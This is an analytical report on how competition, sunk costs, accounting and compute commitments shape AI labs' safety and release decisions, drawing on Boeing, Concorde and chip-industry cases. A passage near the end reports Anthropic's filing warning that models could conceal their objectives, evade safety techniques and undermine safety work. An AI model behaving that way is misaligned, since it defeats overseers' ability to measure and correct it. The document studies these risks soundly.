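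Fewer labs would probably mean less racing. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, which raises the risk that artificial general intelligence causes a disaster if it arrives. Gan also finds that the number of labs matters:

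| Number of labs | Share of compute spent on research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that each lab has its own computing power and that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds its own danger instead, labs may slow down when new ones enter, but in the cases Gan calculated, total risk still rises with the number of labs.

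Even two labs finish much sooner than the 69 months it takes under a common rule. The release game also suggests that reducing competition has a limited benefit. At low release costs, its two labs release four to six times a year when they compete, and still release three or four times a year when they maximize their joint profit.

High training costs may also leave each surviving lab with more money and chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence sooner. Keeping out small competitors could therefore leave fewer labs in the race but make each of them faster.

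Open-weight developers further limit the effect because they can put pressure on the leading labs without matching their models. At the frontier's recent pace, the best open-weight model was about four and a half months behind in May 2026, down from almost nine months in early 2024.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that if all closed labs stopped improving their models, each would lose 41 percent of its market share to open-weight labs in a year. If the gap narrowed again by as much, that loss would rise to about 66 percent. A few expensive labs could therefore agree to slow down together and still lose many of their customers.

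Gan finds that open source could slow a race if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, since no lab could then get ahead. But today's leading labs keep much of their research private, and open-weight models take months to match theirs, so labs can still profit from staying ahead.

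## Can money already spent still sway a lab's decisions?

The calculations so far assume that a lab ignores what it has already spent on a model. Many people, including some chief executives, find this hard. If the people who run AI labs do too, a large training bill could make them reluctant to shelve a faulty model.

### The unfinished plane and the theater tickets

The best-known experiments are in Arkes and Blumer's *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In one, they asked college students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane that conventional radar can't detect. When the project is 90 percent complete, another firm starts selling a radar-evading plane that is faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would still spend the last 10 percent of the research funds to finish their own plane.

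Another 60 students read about the same rival plane, but in their version the company had not started a project. An employee suggested spending its last $1 million of research funds on one, and only 10 of the students agreed.

The two groups didn't face quite the same choice. For about $1 million, the first group could finish a $10 million plane, while the second group could only develop a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer therefore repeated the second scenario with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students agreed. But these students still had to spend far more than the first group to get their plane, and a manager who looked only at future costs might reasonably finish a plane for $1 million and refuse to start one for $10 million.

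A lab with a disappointing but finished model can release it for far less than it would cost to train another, so releasing it isn't necessarily a sign of sunk-cost thinking.

The experiments also suggest that past spending affects how people judge the facts. When Arkes and Blumer asked new groups of students how likely the plane was to succeed financially, those who had already invested gave it a 41 percent chance on average, compared with 34 percent for those who hadn't. A similar bias at a lab could lead people to underestimate how serious a safety fault is or how hard it is to fix.

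In a field experiment, Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned buyers of season tickets to a university theater to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, the 18 people who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those with the small discount and 3.29 for those with the large one. Over the last five plays, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

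This is better evidence than a questionnaire because customers spent their own money and were randomly assigned a price. But only 54 people took part, and the first-half differences are statistically significant at the usual level only in a one-sided test, which is more lenient. The size of the discount also made almost no difference. If sunk costs work the same way at AI labs, a $1 billion training run might not influence managers much more than a $500 million one.

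Studying economics didn't seem to make people less swayed by money they had already spent. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they had paid for two ski trips, one for $100 and one for $50, and could take only one. They expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. About a third chose the $100 trip, whether or not they had studied economics. One of the groups had learned about sunk costs in class earlier that semester.

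Later research generally supports the effect, though its size varies. A review combining 98 measurements found clear evidence that sunk costs influence people. It also found that when people decide how much to use something they have paid for, the effect fades with time, as it did at the theater. The theater effect lasted about six months, longer than the twelve weeks a typical frontier model takes to lose half its market share on OpenRouter.

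### Does responsibility make people hold on?

Students were more willing to finish the plane when they imagined themselves as the company's president. When Arkes and Blumer described the company in the third person, 37 of 58 students (64 percent) said they would finish the plane, compared with 85 percent in the original version. A similar comparison using the ski trips found no difference, so Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about the effect of responsibility.

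Barry Staw studied responsibility more directly in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to act as a company's financial executive. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development, while the others learned that a previous executive had made the choice. All the students then saw five years of results, which showed the chosen division doing either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

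Students who had personally chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million. The other three groups gave the chosen division about $8 million to $9.5 million. Staw concluded that people commit more to a failing choice to justify having made it, a pattern he called escalation of commitment.

His result has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers, about 50 percent more people than Staw had. Participants gave more money to divisions that were doing well, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. However, the new version left out Staw's request that the responsible students briefly justify their first choice, which might have made them more committed to it.

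Other attempts have had mixed results:

- FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a second attempt, from 2022, with a mixed outcome.
- *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans in advance, found partial support for Staw.
- Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, adapted the design to the standard methods of experimental economics. Participants reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and when the news meant a financial loss.

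Sunk-cost effects may also be weaker in actual investments than in imagined ones. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) asked participants whether they wanted to put more money into a project after an initial investment, and did not find the usual sunk-cost bias. According to Białek and colleagues, the same participants showed the bias in hypothetical scenarios but the reverse in the investment task.

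These experiments can't settle what a lab's executives would do, since students in a short exercise have no careers, colleagues or investors to worry about.

### Evidence from corporate takeovers

Sunk-cost effects are hard to measure in real businesses because companies usually pay more for things they expect more from. A lab might persist with its most expensive model because it had the most reason to believe in that project when it funded it, and the money already spent might have no influence.

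*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) avoids this problem by studying mergers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. Several months can pass between the agreement and completion. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay one million shares, worth $100 each, for a $100 million business. If the stock market rises by 8.5 percent before completion and the buyer's shares rise with it, the buyer pays $108.5 million for the same business. The extra cost is unrelated to how promising the business looked when the buyer agreed to the deal.

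Guenzel collected such deals by American companies since 1980 and checked which buyers later sold the businesses they had acquired. The median deal cost $99 million. He ranked the deals by how much market movements raised or lowered their cost. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of cost increase made the buyer 8 to 9 percent less likely to sell the business in a given period. Moving from the 50th to the 65th percentile in stock performance after the merger had about the same effect.

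Market movements could have affected these decisions in other ways, so he ran two checks. The first used market movements from after the deal closed, when they could no longer change the price, and the second used deals that fixed the price in dollars. Market movements didn't predict later sales in either check, so the cost itself was probably responsible.

The effect was 30 to 50 percent smaller after the chief executive who had made the acquisition left. It was larger at companies that were not short of money, perhaps because a company that needs cash can't afford to keep a poor business for long.

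This evidence is much closer to an AI lab's situation than a questionnaire about an imaginary plane. But the effect is modest, and the differences in cost were small compared with those between cheap and expensive training runs. A company can also keep a mediocre subsidiary for decades, while a frontier model loses most of its customers within a year. Releasing a product with a known fault also differs from keeping a business too long, because it can harm outsiders and expose the company to lawsuits.

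### When it makes sense to carry on

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue that it is often rational to let past spending influence a decision, because it can contain information about the future. If a project needs a fixed amount of work, a company that has spent more has less left to do, so continuing becomes more attractive.

What a lab learns from past spending can also be a reason to stop. Suppose a lab thinks a safety fault is equally likely to be easy or hard to fix. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of fixing an easy fault and a 5 percent chance of fixing a hard one, so the first attempt has a 27.5 percent chance of success. After three failures, the probability that the fault is easy falls to about 13 percent, and the next attempt has only about an 11 percent chance of working. The lab should now be less willing to pay for another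 attempt because the failures suggest that the fault is hard to fix. If it had spent the same money and learned nothing, it would have no reason to change its mind.

McAfee and colleagues also argue that a company may benefit from a reputation for finishing what it starts. Partners are more willing to invest in a project if they expect the company to finish it. An AI lab that often cancelled models might find it harder to persuade cloud providers to build data centers for it, or customers to plan around its next release.

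Limited money is another possible explanation for why a company continues a project it has already spent heavily on. If the project has used most of the budget, the company may not be able to start a better one, so finishing the first is its best remaining option. This could apply to a small developer that can afford only one large training run.

A manager may also continue a failing project to protect their own career. In a 1989 model by Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut, a manager learns privately that a project is going badly. Dropping it would show outsiders that the manager had chosen poorly, so the manager continues even though the company would be better off stopping.

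Continuing a failing project protects the manager's reputation only if outsiders don't know it is failing. By this reasoning, outside evaluators who can see a lab's test results would make it easier for managers to stop, even if the evaluators found no faults themselves.

In a Harvard dissertation, Umphres (2020) found that observers judge people more favorably for continuing with an investment. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, participants rated people who had already invested as more competent, warm and confident if those people chose to invest more. The pattern reversed for people who had not invested before.

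But career concerns don't seem to explain the takeover results. Guenzel found no sign that younger chief executives, who have longer careers ahead of them, drove the effect. It was stronger at smaller companies, whose chief executives he expected to be less sophisticated. He concluded that psychology was an important part of the explanation. Frontier labs are not small companies, so the effect might be weaker there.

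A lab could release a faulty model because its managers are confused about sunk costs or because they are worried about their reputations. The reason may not matter to the public, but it affects the remedy. Outside scrutiny should help if managers are hiding bad news. If they sincerely overestimate their model's chances, giving the decision to someone who didn't approve the training run may work better.

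### How accounting can make stopping look expensive

A company that expenses its research deducts the cost from profit in the period when it does the work. If it capitalizes the cost, it records an asset and amortizes it over later years. When the asset loses its value, the company has to write off the cost it has not yet amortized.

Suppose a lab spends $250 million a quarter for two quarters on training a model, then shelves it in the third:

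| Quarter | Charge if the lab expenses training | Charge if the lab capitalizes training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250 million | None |
| 2 | $250 million | None |
| 3 (lab shelves the model) | None | $500 million |

The lab has spent the same $500 million whether it expenses or capitalizes the cost. But if it capitalizes the cost, shelving the model produces a sudden $500 million loss that investors will notice, and a manager can postpone that loss by continuing with the model.

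In an experiment for his 2010 paper, *R&D Capitalization and Reputation-Driven Real Earnings Management*, Nicholas Seybert had managers decide whether to keep investing in a research project that was no longer worth continuing. Managers responsible for starting the project were more likely to overinvest in it when the company capitalized its costs. Seybert attributed this to concern for their reputations, because abandoning a capitalized project draws attention to the failure.

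Boeing uses a third method, called program accounting, for the cost of building its planes. It estimates the average cost of all the planes it expects to sell in a program and charges that average against each sale. The first planes cost much more than the average to build, so Boeing carries the excess forward as an asset and expects to make up for it on later planes, which cost less to build.

In an invented example, a manufacturer expects to sell 100 planes for $100 million each and to build them for $80 million each on average. The first 20 cost $140 million each. The manufacturer reports a profit of $400 million on them, although they cost $800 million more to build than they sold for, and carries $1.2 billion of their cost forward. If it cancels the program at this point, it has to write off the $1.2 billion.

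Suppose the manufacturer then discovers that the other 80 planes will cost $105 million each. It should cancel the program, because it would lose $5 million on each plane. If it admits the higher cost, it has to report the expected losses immediately, as Boeing has done on its 777X program. Continuing would then mean a charge of $1.6 billion, compared with $1.2 billion for cancelling. Managers can avoid both charges only by keeping an optimistic estimate. Program accounting therefore gives them a reason to delay recognizing bad news, and the program may continue too long as a result.

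### How Anthropic accounts for training

American accounting rules generally require companies to expense research and development, but other rules allow or require them to capitalize some software costs once a project has passed its early stages, so a training run may not always be expensed. International standards require companies to capitalize development costs once they can show, among other things, that the product is technically feasible and likely to earn money. A developer using those standards could therefore have a training asset to write off.

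Anthropic appears to expense its training costs as it incurs them. In early 2025, its compute and infrastructure expense was two and a half times its revenue. If it had capitalized its training runs, it would have recorded most of their cost as an expense later.

Anthropic's more recent figures also suggest that most of its compute spending goes to research and training. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving tokens to customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Its total compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion, so about $6.5 billion went to other uses, probably mainly research and training. Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for the research and development of future models. That exceeds the $8.9 billion total, so it probably includes staff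 and other research costs.

If Anthropic does expense its training, its accounts would already include the cost by the time a model is finished. Shelving the model would lose its future sales but leave no training asset to write off. The mechanism in Seybert's experiment would then not apply, although managers can still remember what a model cost when it isn't on the balance sheet.

However, expensing can discourage retraining. If Anthropic had repeated a $500 million training run in the third quarter of 2026, its operating loss for the quarter would have grown from $567 million to almost $1.1 billion. If it had capitalized the run, it would have spread the charge over later periods. A lab that wants to report a profit soon may be tempted to postpone an expensive repair, even if it is worthwhile.

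Capitalization matters much more for the chips. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar argues that companies spread the cost of AI chips over five or six years even though the chips are useful for only one to three. He calculates that if Microsoft spends $40 billion a year on computing hardware that lasts three years, replacing it costs about $13 billion a year, but depreciating it over six years reduces the reported annual cost to $6.5 billion. The 2026 compute shortage may have kept older chips useful for longer than he expected.

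Money already spent on chips affects a lab mainly through the prices its suppliers charge. Kshirsagar argues that low reported costs help cloud companies offer favorable terms to the labs they have invested in, and that the cloud companies will face the full cost later. If a lab shelves a model, the chips still have value because they can be used to train or run another one.

### Bills that are still to come

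According to Kahn, Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Leases for chips bring the total to as much as $750 billion. Anthropic must pay for much of the cloud computing no matter how much its customers use its models.

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need about seven years of revenue to cover its $475 billion in cloud commitments. In June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, roughly 2% of that amount. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic says in the filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

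If Anthropic must make a payment whether or not it delays a model, the payment should not affect that decision, just as a training bill it has already paid should not. Future commitments can still influence the decision in two ways.

First, reserving computing power in advance changes what retraining costs. Suppose a repair needs computing power that the lab has already reserved for $150 million. If those chips would otherwise sit idle, using them costs the lab nothing extra. If they are serving customers at a 60 percent gross margin, and computing is the only serving cost, they bring in $375 million of revenue, which the lab would lose by diverting them to the repair. It could instead buy more computing power for the repair, if it can find enough for less than $375 million.

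Large commitments could therefore make retraining cheap when demand is weak and expensive when it is strong. Anthropic faced strong demand during its compute shortage in the third quarter of 2026.

Second, a lab that is running short of cash needs money now more than it needs money later. The earlier rule was to repair a fault when its expected cost to the lab (*H*) exceeds the combined costs of repair (*R*) and delay (*D*). Suppose a dollar today is worth 1 + *k* dollars to the lab because borrowing or selling shares would be expensive, and that the losses from the fault would come later, when money is no longer tight. The lab then repairs the fault only if

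*H* > (1 + *k*) × (*R* + *D*)

If repairing a fault costs $50 million and the delay costs $90 million, a lab with plenty of cash makes the repair when *H* is above $140 million. If *k* is 0.25, the threshold rises to $175 million. The shortage of cash would change the decision for any fault with *H* between those two figures.

Bankruptcy makes the problem worse, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If an uninsured lab worth $2 billion causes $10 billion of damage, other people bear at least $8 billion of it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A lab close to failure might therefore take risks that a healthy one would avoid.

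Anthropic isn't close to failure. Mowshowitz calculates that it has $131 billion on hand out of the $141 billion it has raised. He also says that an $80 billion loss in its accounts came from notes whose value rose with its shares, and that investors have in effect already converted those notes into stock. Ordinary debt therefore seems to put little pressure on the company now, but the pressure would grow if revenue stopped rising before the large payments came due.

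Anthropic is trying to reduce this risk. According to Kahn, it offers business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts that commit them to a minimum spend and can't be canceled. These contracts should also make safety delays less expensive, because the customers would keep paying while they waited for a new model.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Public shareholders could add to the pressure by punishing a company that misses its targets, but they will have little direct control over Anthropic. According to its filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose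 and the interests of people affected by its conduct.

Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will do much for safety. He describes it as a body for good governance and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Shareholders can also influence the founders without outvoting them, because a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' stock.

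Founder control might stop impatient investors from cutting a safety delay short, but it also keeps the people who approved the training runs in charge of what happens to the models. In Guenzel's study, the sunk-cost effect shrank after the chief executive who had made the acquisition left. Anthropic's structure makes such a departure less likely.

The risk factors that Nolan describes mostly concern harm from the models, not sales lost to safety work. The filing warns that misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers don't intend, could act harmfully without human intervention. It also says that models write a growing share of Anthropic's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or the training of later models.

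The filing also warns that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result." When test results are less conclusive, managers making late decisions have more room for the kind of optimism that Arkes and Blumer found among students who had already invested in their plane.

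Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but will slow AI development only if the rest of the industry does too. He says the filing presents automated AI research as the core of the business plan and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the filing plays down how much the company is willing to sacrifice for safety. A prospectus has to sell shares as well as warn buyers, so it may not be a good guide to what Anthropic would do if it found a serious fault.

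### Which of these links apply to AI labs?

Neither the experiments nor the takeover study involved AI labs. The table separates what researchers or companies have documented from what is still inference.

| Proposed link | Evidence elsewhere | Evidence at AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Past spending makes people continue | Experiments with mixed results and a study of takeovers | No direct test |
| Managers continue in order to protect their reputations | A theoretical model and experiments | No direct test |
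| Capitalizing research makes stopping harder | An experiment with managers | No direct test, and Anthropic appears to expense training |
| Compute commitments increase the need for revenue | Follows from the contracts | Anthropic says so in its filing |
| The need for revenue weakens safety decisions | Economic reasoning | Inference only |

The retirement dates of AI models can't answer the first question. If sunk costs reduced the rate at which labs retire models by 8 to 9 percent, as they did the rate at which companies sold acquired businesses, a model that would have lasted 16 months would last about 17 and a half. Models' lifespans often differ by more than that for other reasons, such as how much notice customers get.

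A better test would copy Guenzel's method and look for unexpected costs. Two training runs may start with the same budget and produce equally good models, but hardware failures or a jump in the price of computing power may make one cost much more. If labs kept the more expensive models longer, or resisted repairing them even when the repairs cost the same, past spending would be the likely reason. Only the labs have the records needed for this comparison.

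## What do aircraft and chip programs show about cadence and late faults?

Aircraft makers and chipmakers have faced similar decisions for decades, and much more of their record is public. They spend heavily on a design before selling anything, compete with rivals that keep improving, and sometimes discover a serious fault just before or after a product goes on sale.

### How an airliner repays its development cost

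An aircraft maker recovers the cost of designing a plane from the profit on each delivery. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites an analyst's 2011 estimates that a completely new Boeing airliner would cost about $10 billion to develop and that putting new engines on the existing 737 would cost about $3 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's later estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each re-engined plane. At that profit, ignoring interest, Boeing would recover $3 billion after 200 to 250 deliveries and $10 billion after about 670 to 830.

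The profit on each plane also changes over time, because the first planes take much more work to build than later ones. Engineers often describe this with a 20 percent learning curve, which means the labor needed to build a plane falls by 20 percent each time the total number built doubles. If the first plane takes a million hours, the second takes 800,000, the fourth 640,000 and the hundredth about 230,000.

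Benkard tested this idea in *Learning and Forgetting* on the L-1011, a wide-body airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Lockheed gave him the labor hours for each of the 250 planes. By the 112th plane, the hours had fallen to about a sixth of the first plane's, but then they started to rise again, which a simple learning curve can't explain.

Benkard's explanation is that a company's experience fades as workers leave or move to other jobs. Let *E* be a company's experience this month, *E*₀ its experience last month, *q* the number of planes it completed last month and *δ* the share of experience that survives from one month to the next:

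*E* = *δ* × *E*₀ + *q*

Benkard estimated *δ*, the share of experience a company retains from one month to the next, at 0.96, so only 61 percent survives a year. At a constant rate of production, experience levels off at 25 times monthly output. A company that builds three planes a month can sustain three times as much experience as one that builds one, which would roughly halve the labor per plane at the learning rates he estimated. Stopping a production line for a redesign is therefore expensive even if the redesign itself is cheap.

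This is one reason manufacturers prefer a derivative, a new model based on an existing design. About 70 percent of the production tasks carried over from the standard L-1011 to a version with a shorter fuselage, and Benkard expects less would carry over to a completely different aircraft. Airlines also save money because they can keep many of the same spare parts and retrain their pilots more quickly.

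### Two planes that never repaid their cost

Benkard (2004), in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft*, found that Lockheed sold the L-1011 below production cost for essentially all 14 years that it built the plane. It lost about $2.5 billion on production, in addition to about $2.5 billion in development costs. Lockheed could have avoided much of the production loss by stopping earlier, so the program looks like a clear case of sunk-cost thinking.

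Benkard built a model of competition between makers of wide-body aircraft to find out whether a company that ignored sunk costs might have done the same. In the model, a company decides each year whether to drop a plane, how many to build and whether to launch another. Building planes at a loss can be worthwhile because the experience makes later ones cheaper to build. A plane's appeal to airlines can also rise or fall by chance.

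Benkard estimated costs and demand without assuming that companies behave rationally, so he could compare his model's predictions with the companies' behavior. The model roughly reproduced Lockheed's prices and when it quit. Lockheed always had a reasonable chance of doing better later, so continuing was consistent with maximizing profit. Its years of losses don't prove that its managers were influenced by the money they had already spent, though they may have been.

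An AI lab would find it harder to justify years of losses on one model this way. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so a lab doesn't need to sell thousands of copies to learn how to make them cheaply.

The sunk cost fallacy is also called the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together. When the two governments signed their agreement in 1962, they expected development to cost less than £200 million. It cost more than £1 billion, and only 14 planes entered airline service, all with the two countries' national airlines.

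The British and French governments had reasons to continue Concorde besides past spending. Their agreement had no withdrawal clause, and when a new British government wanted to cancel in 1964, its lawyers warned that France could sue for damages, which Britain could avoid by continuing. Both governments also cared about jobs and national prestige, so Concorde is weaker evidence for the sunk cost fallacy than its reputation suggests.

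### Why Boeing put new engines on an old plane

The Boeing 737 MAX is a better-documented case. It was the twelfth derivative of the 737, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967.

In December 2010, Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, whose new engines promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the head of Boeing's airliner business, James Albaugh, told employees in January 2011 that he didn't think Boeing would re-engine the 737. He expected the company to build a completely new small plane by about the end of the decade.

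That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than ten years, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. In July, American ordered 260 Airbus planes and committed to 100 re-engined 737s. Boeing announced the 737 MAX in August, with commitments from five customers for 496 planes.

Boeing probably changed its mind between January and August because it risked losing a major customer. Its past investment in the 737 barely changed over those months, so it can't explain the shift. Avoidable costs help explain why Boeing chose new engines, which would cost about $7 billion less than a new plane and be ready sooner.

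Boeing's past investment made a derivative cheaper because the company already had a factory, a certified design and customers with thousands of trained pilots. Taking these assets into account was not a sunk-cost error, because they were still useful.

### A promise that made safety features expensive

Boeing promised airlines that pilots who flew the previous model, the 737 NG, wouldn't need simulator training to fly the 737 MAX. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots couldn't fly the two models interchangeably. Southwest later planned to have nearly 400 of the planes by 2026, so breaking the promise could have cost Boeing almost $400 million at Southwest alone.

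Simulator training would also have been slow for the airlines. Even in January 2020, Southwest had only three MAX simulators for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American had one for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s.

The promise gave Boeing a reason to leave out anything that might require more training. The committee found that this influenced Boeing's decision not to install a synthetic airspeed indicator, which checks the plane's airspeed sensors. Boeing also got an exemption from a rule that would have required a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. In an internal presentation from 2012, an employee warned that complying would mean "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and more pilot training. The presentation suggested telling the FAA that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety.

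The most dangerous decision concerned the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing added it because the new, larger engines had to be mounted higher and further forward, which made the plane more likely to pitch upward in some conditions. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air.

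In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the outcome "catastrophic." In 2015, an engineer raised concerns about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. Boeing kept the design because it assumed that pilots would react quickly, and it did not tell the FAA about the test. Boeing therefore had evidence of the problem when a redesign would have been much cheaper than a recall, years before it delivered the first plane in May 2017.

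### The crashes and the repair

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In December, the FAA estimated that MCAS could cause another 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 40 years would mean one every two or three years, so officials who trusted the estimate may have thought waiting a few months was a small risk. On March 10, 2019, another sensor failure triggered MCAS on a second MAX, which crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

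Regulators around the world then grounded the plane. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it used both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly. Pilots also had to complete the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

By January 2020, Boeing estimated that the MAX crisis would cost it nearly $19 billion. That is almost twice the estimated cost of designing a new plane. It also equals the profit on about 1,300 to 1,600 MAX aircraft, based on Moody's estimate of the profit per plane. A year later, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to its airline customers, to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

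Even if Boeing had to pay Southwest the full $400 million, a safer design would have been worthwhile if it lowered the probability of a $19 billion loss by a little over two percentage points. This estimate omits other airlines' claims and the cost of the design work, which would raise that threshold, and the value of the 346 lives lost, which would lower it.

### Was Boeing protecting money it had already spent?

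Most of the internal documents the committee cites concern costs Boeing had not yet paid, including simulator training, delays and design changes. These costs and competition from Airbus explain Boeing's choices well without any sunk-cost effect.

Boeing accepted a late repair to the MAX when the repair was quick and another company had made the faulty part, which supports this explanation. In May 2017, after Boeing had finished developing the plane and less than a week before the first delivery, the engine manufacturer warned that some engine discs might be defective. Boeing suspended flights of all 21 MAX aircraft and sent about 30 engines back for inspection. The suspension was short, and Boeing made the first delivery on May 16.

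Boeing handled another fault much worse. Employees knew that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed didn't work on most MAX planes, but Boeing kept delivering them without telling airlines, pilots or the FAA. Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety, which may be why Boeing didn't treat the repair as urgent. A company can neglect a fault because it expects little harm, regardless of how much it has spent on the product.

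The committee also argues that Boeing needed the MAX to be profitable because it was losing so much money on another airliner, the 787. An aviation analyst put the 787's production losses at more than $26 billion by January 2015. Such losses can affect another program if they leave a company short of cash, but Boeing spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks between 2013 and 2019. It could have afforded a safer MAX, so pressure to increase profits is a more convincing explanation than a lack of money.

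Official reviews disagree about whether it mattered that the FAA certified the MAX as a derivative. Experts told a committee appointed by the transportation secretary that certifying it as a new design would not have made it safer. A panel of technical experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that the FAA's process worked for individual changes but didn't properly assess their combined effect. Boeing had listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous model.

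AI labs could have the same problem if they evaluate each small update only against the previous version. It happened with the Boeing 737 MAX even though a regulator had to approve every new version of the 737.

### How chipmakers correct a design

When engineers finish designing a chip, they send the design to a factory, a step they call tape-out. The factory makes a set of masks, plates that carry the circuit pattern for each layer, and uses them to print the circuits on silicon. A mask set for an advanced chip can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the first finished chips take months to arrive.

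If tests then reveal a fault, the company may need a respin, which means changing the design, making new masks and waiting for new chips. Fixing some faults requires new masks for only a few layers of wiring, which takes less time and money. Engineers call each revision a stepping and give it a label such as A0 or B1.

Chipmakers publish lists of errata, the known ways in which a chip departs from its specification, and often say they don't plan to fix a particular one. They can correct some faults after sale by updating the microcode, a layer of instructions inside the processor that a computer can replace each time it starts. A respin is like repeating a training run, while a microcode update is closer to adding a filter or doing a little more post-training.

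### The Pentium's division error

Intel learned in 1994 that a minor technical fault can become very expensive. Its Pentium processor divided numbers using a built-in table with five missing entries, so a few divisions gave slightly wrong answers. Intel's engineers found the error that summer and corrected it in later chips, but the company didn't announce it. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, discovered it independently and made it public in the autumn.

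Intel said that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, and at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. IBM estimated that a heavy spreadsheet user might encounter it every 24 days, and stopped shipping computers with the affected chips. In December, Intel agreed to replace any faulty Pentium on request. It took a charge of $475 million, about a fifth of its profit for the year.

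Intel corrected the design with little trouble, but dealing with the chips it had already sold was expensive because it couldn't update the Pentium's microcode. It introduced that ability with its next processor, the Pentium Pro, in 1995. Intel had also underestimated customers' reaction, so its estimate of *H*, the expected cost of leaving the fault in place in the earlier repair rule, was much too low. An AI lab that considers only how often a fault occurs could make the same mistake.

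### A software fix that came too late for some chips

By 2024, Intel could update its processors remotely, but updates couldn't solve every problem. Many owners of its 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors reported crashes, which Intel traced to a circuit that aged too quickly at high voltage and temperature. One cause was faulty microcode, which made processors request more voltage than they needed.

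Intel released microcode updates in August and September 2024 to prevent further damage, but they couldn't repair processors that had already deteriorated. Intel also extended the warranty on affected chips by two years and replaced damaged ones.

AI labs face a similar limit. A lab can change or withdraw a model within hours, but it can't undo a cyberattack that someone has already carried out with the model's help.

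### Blackwell and the yearly schedule

Before it began large-scale deliveries of its Blackwell chips, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train and run AI models, found that too many of them were defective. In August 2024, Nvidia said it had changed one of Blackwell's masks to improve the yield, the share of chips that work. According to Quartz, chief executive Jensen Huang said that "there were no functional changes necessary."

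CRN, a technology trade publication, describes reports from earlier that month of a delay of three months or more to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia still planned to ship them in the fourth quarter, the late end of the range it had previously announced (Fortune, 2024). The delay therefore seems to have been about one quarter at most.

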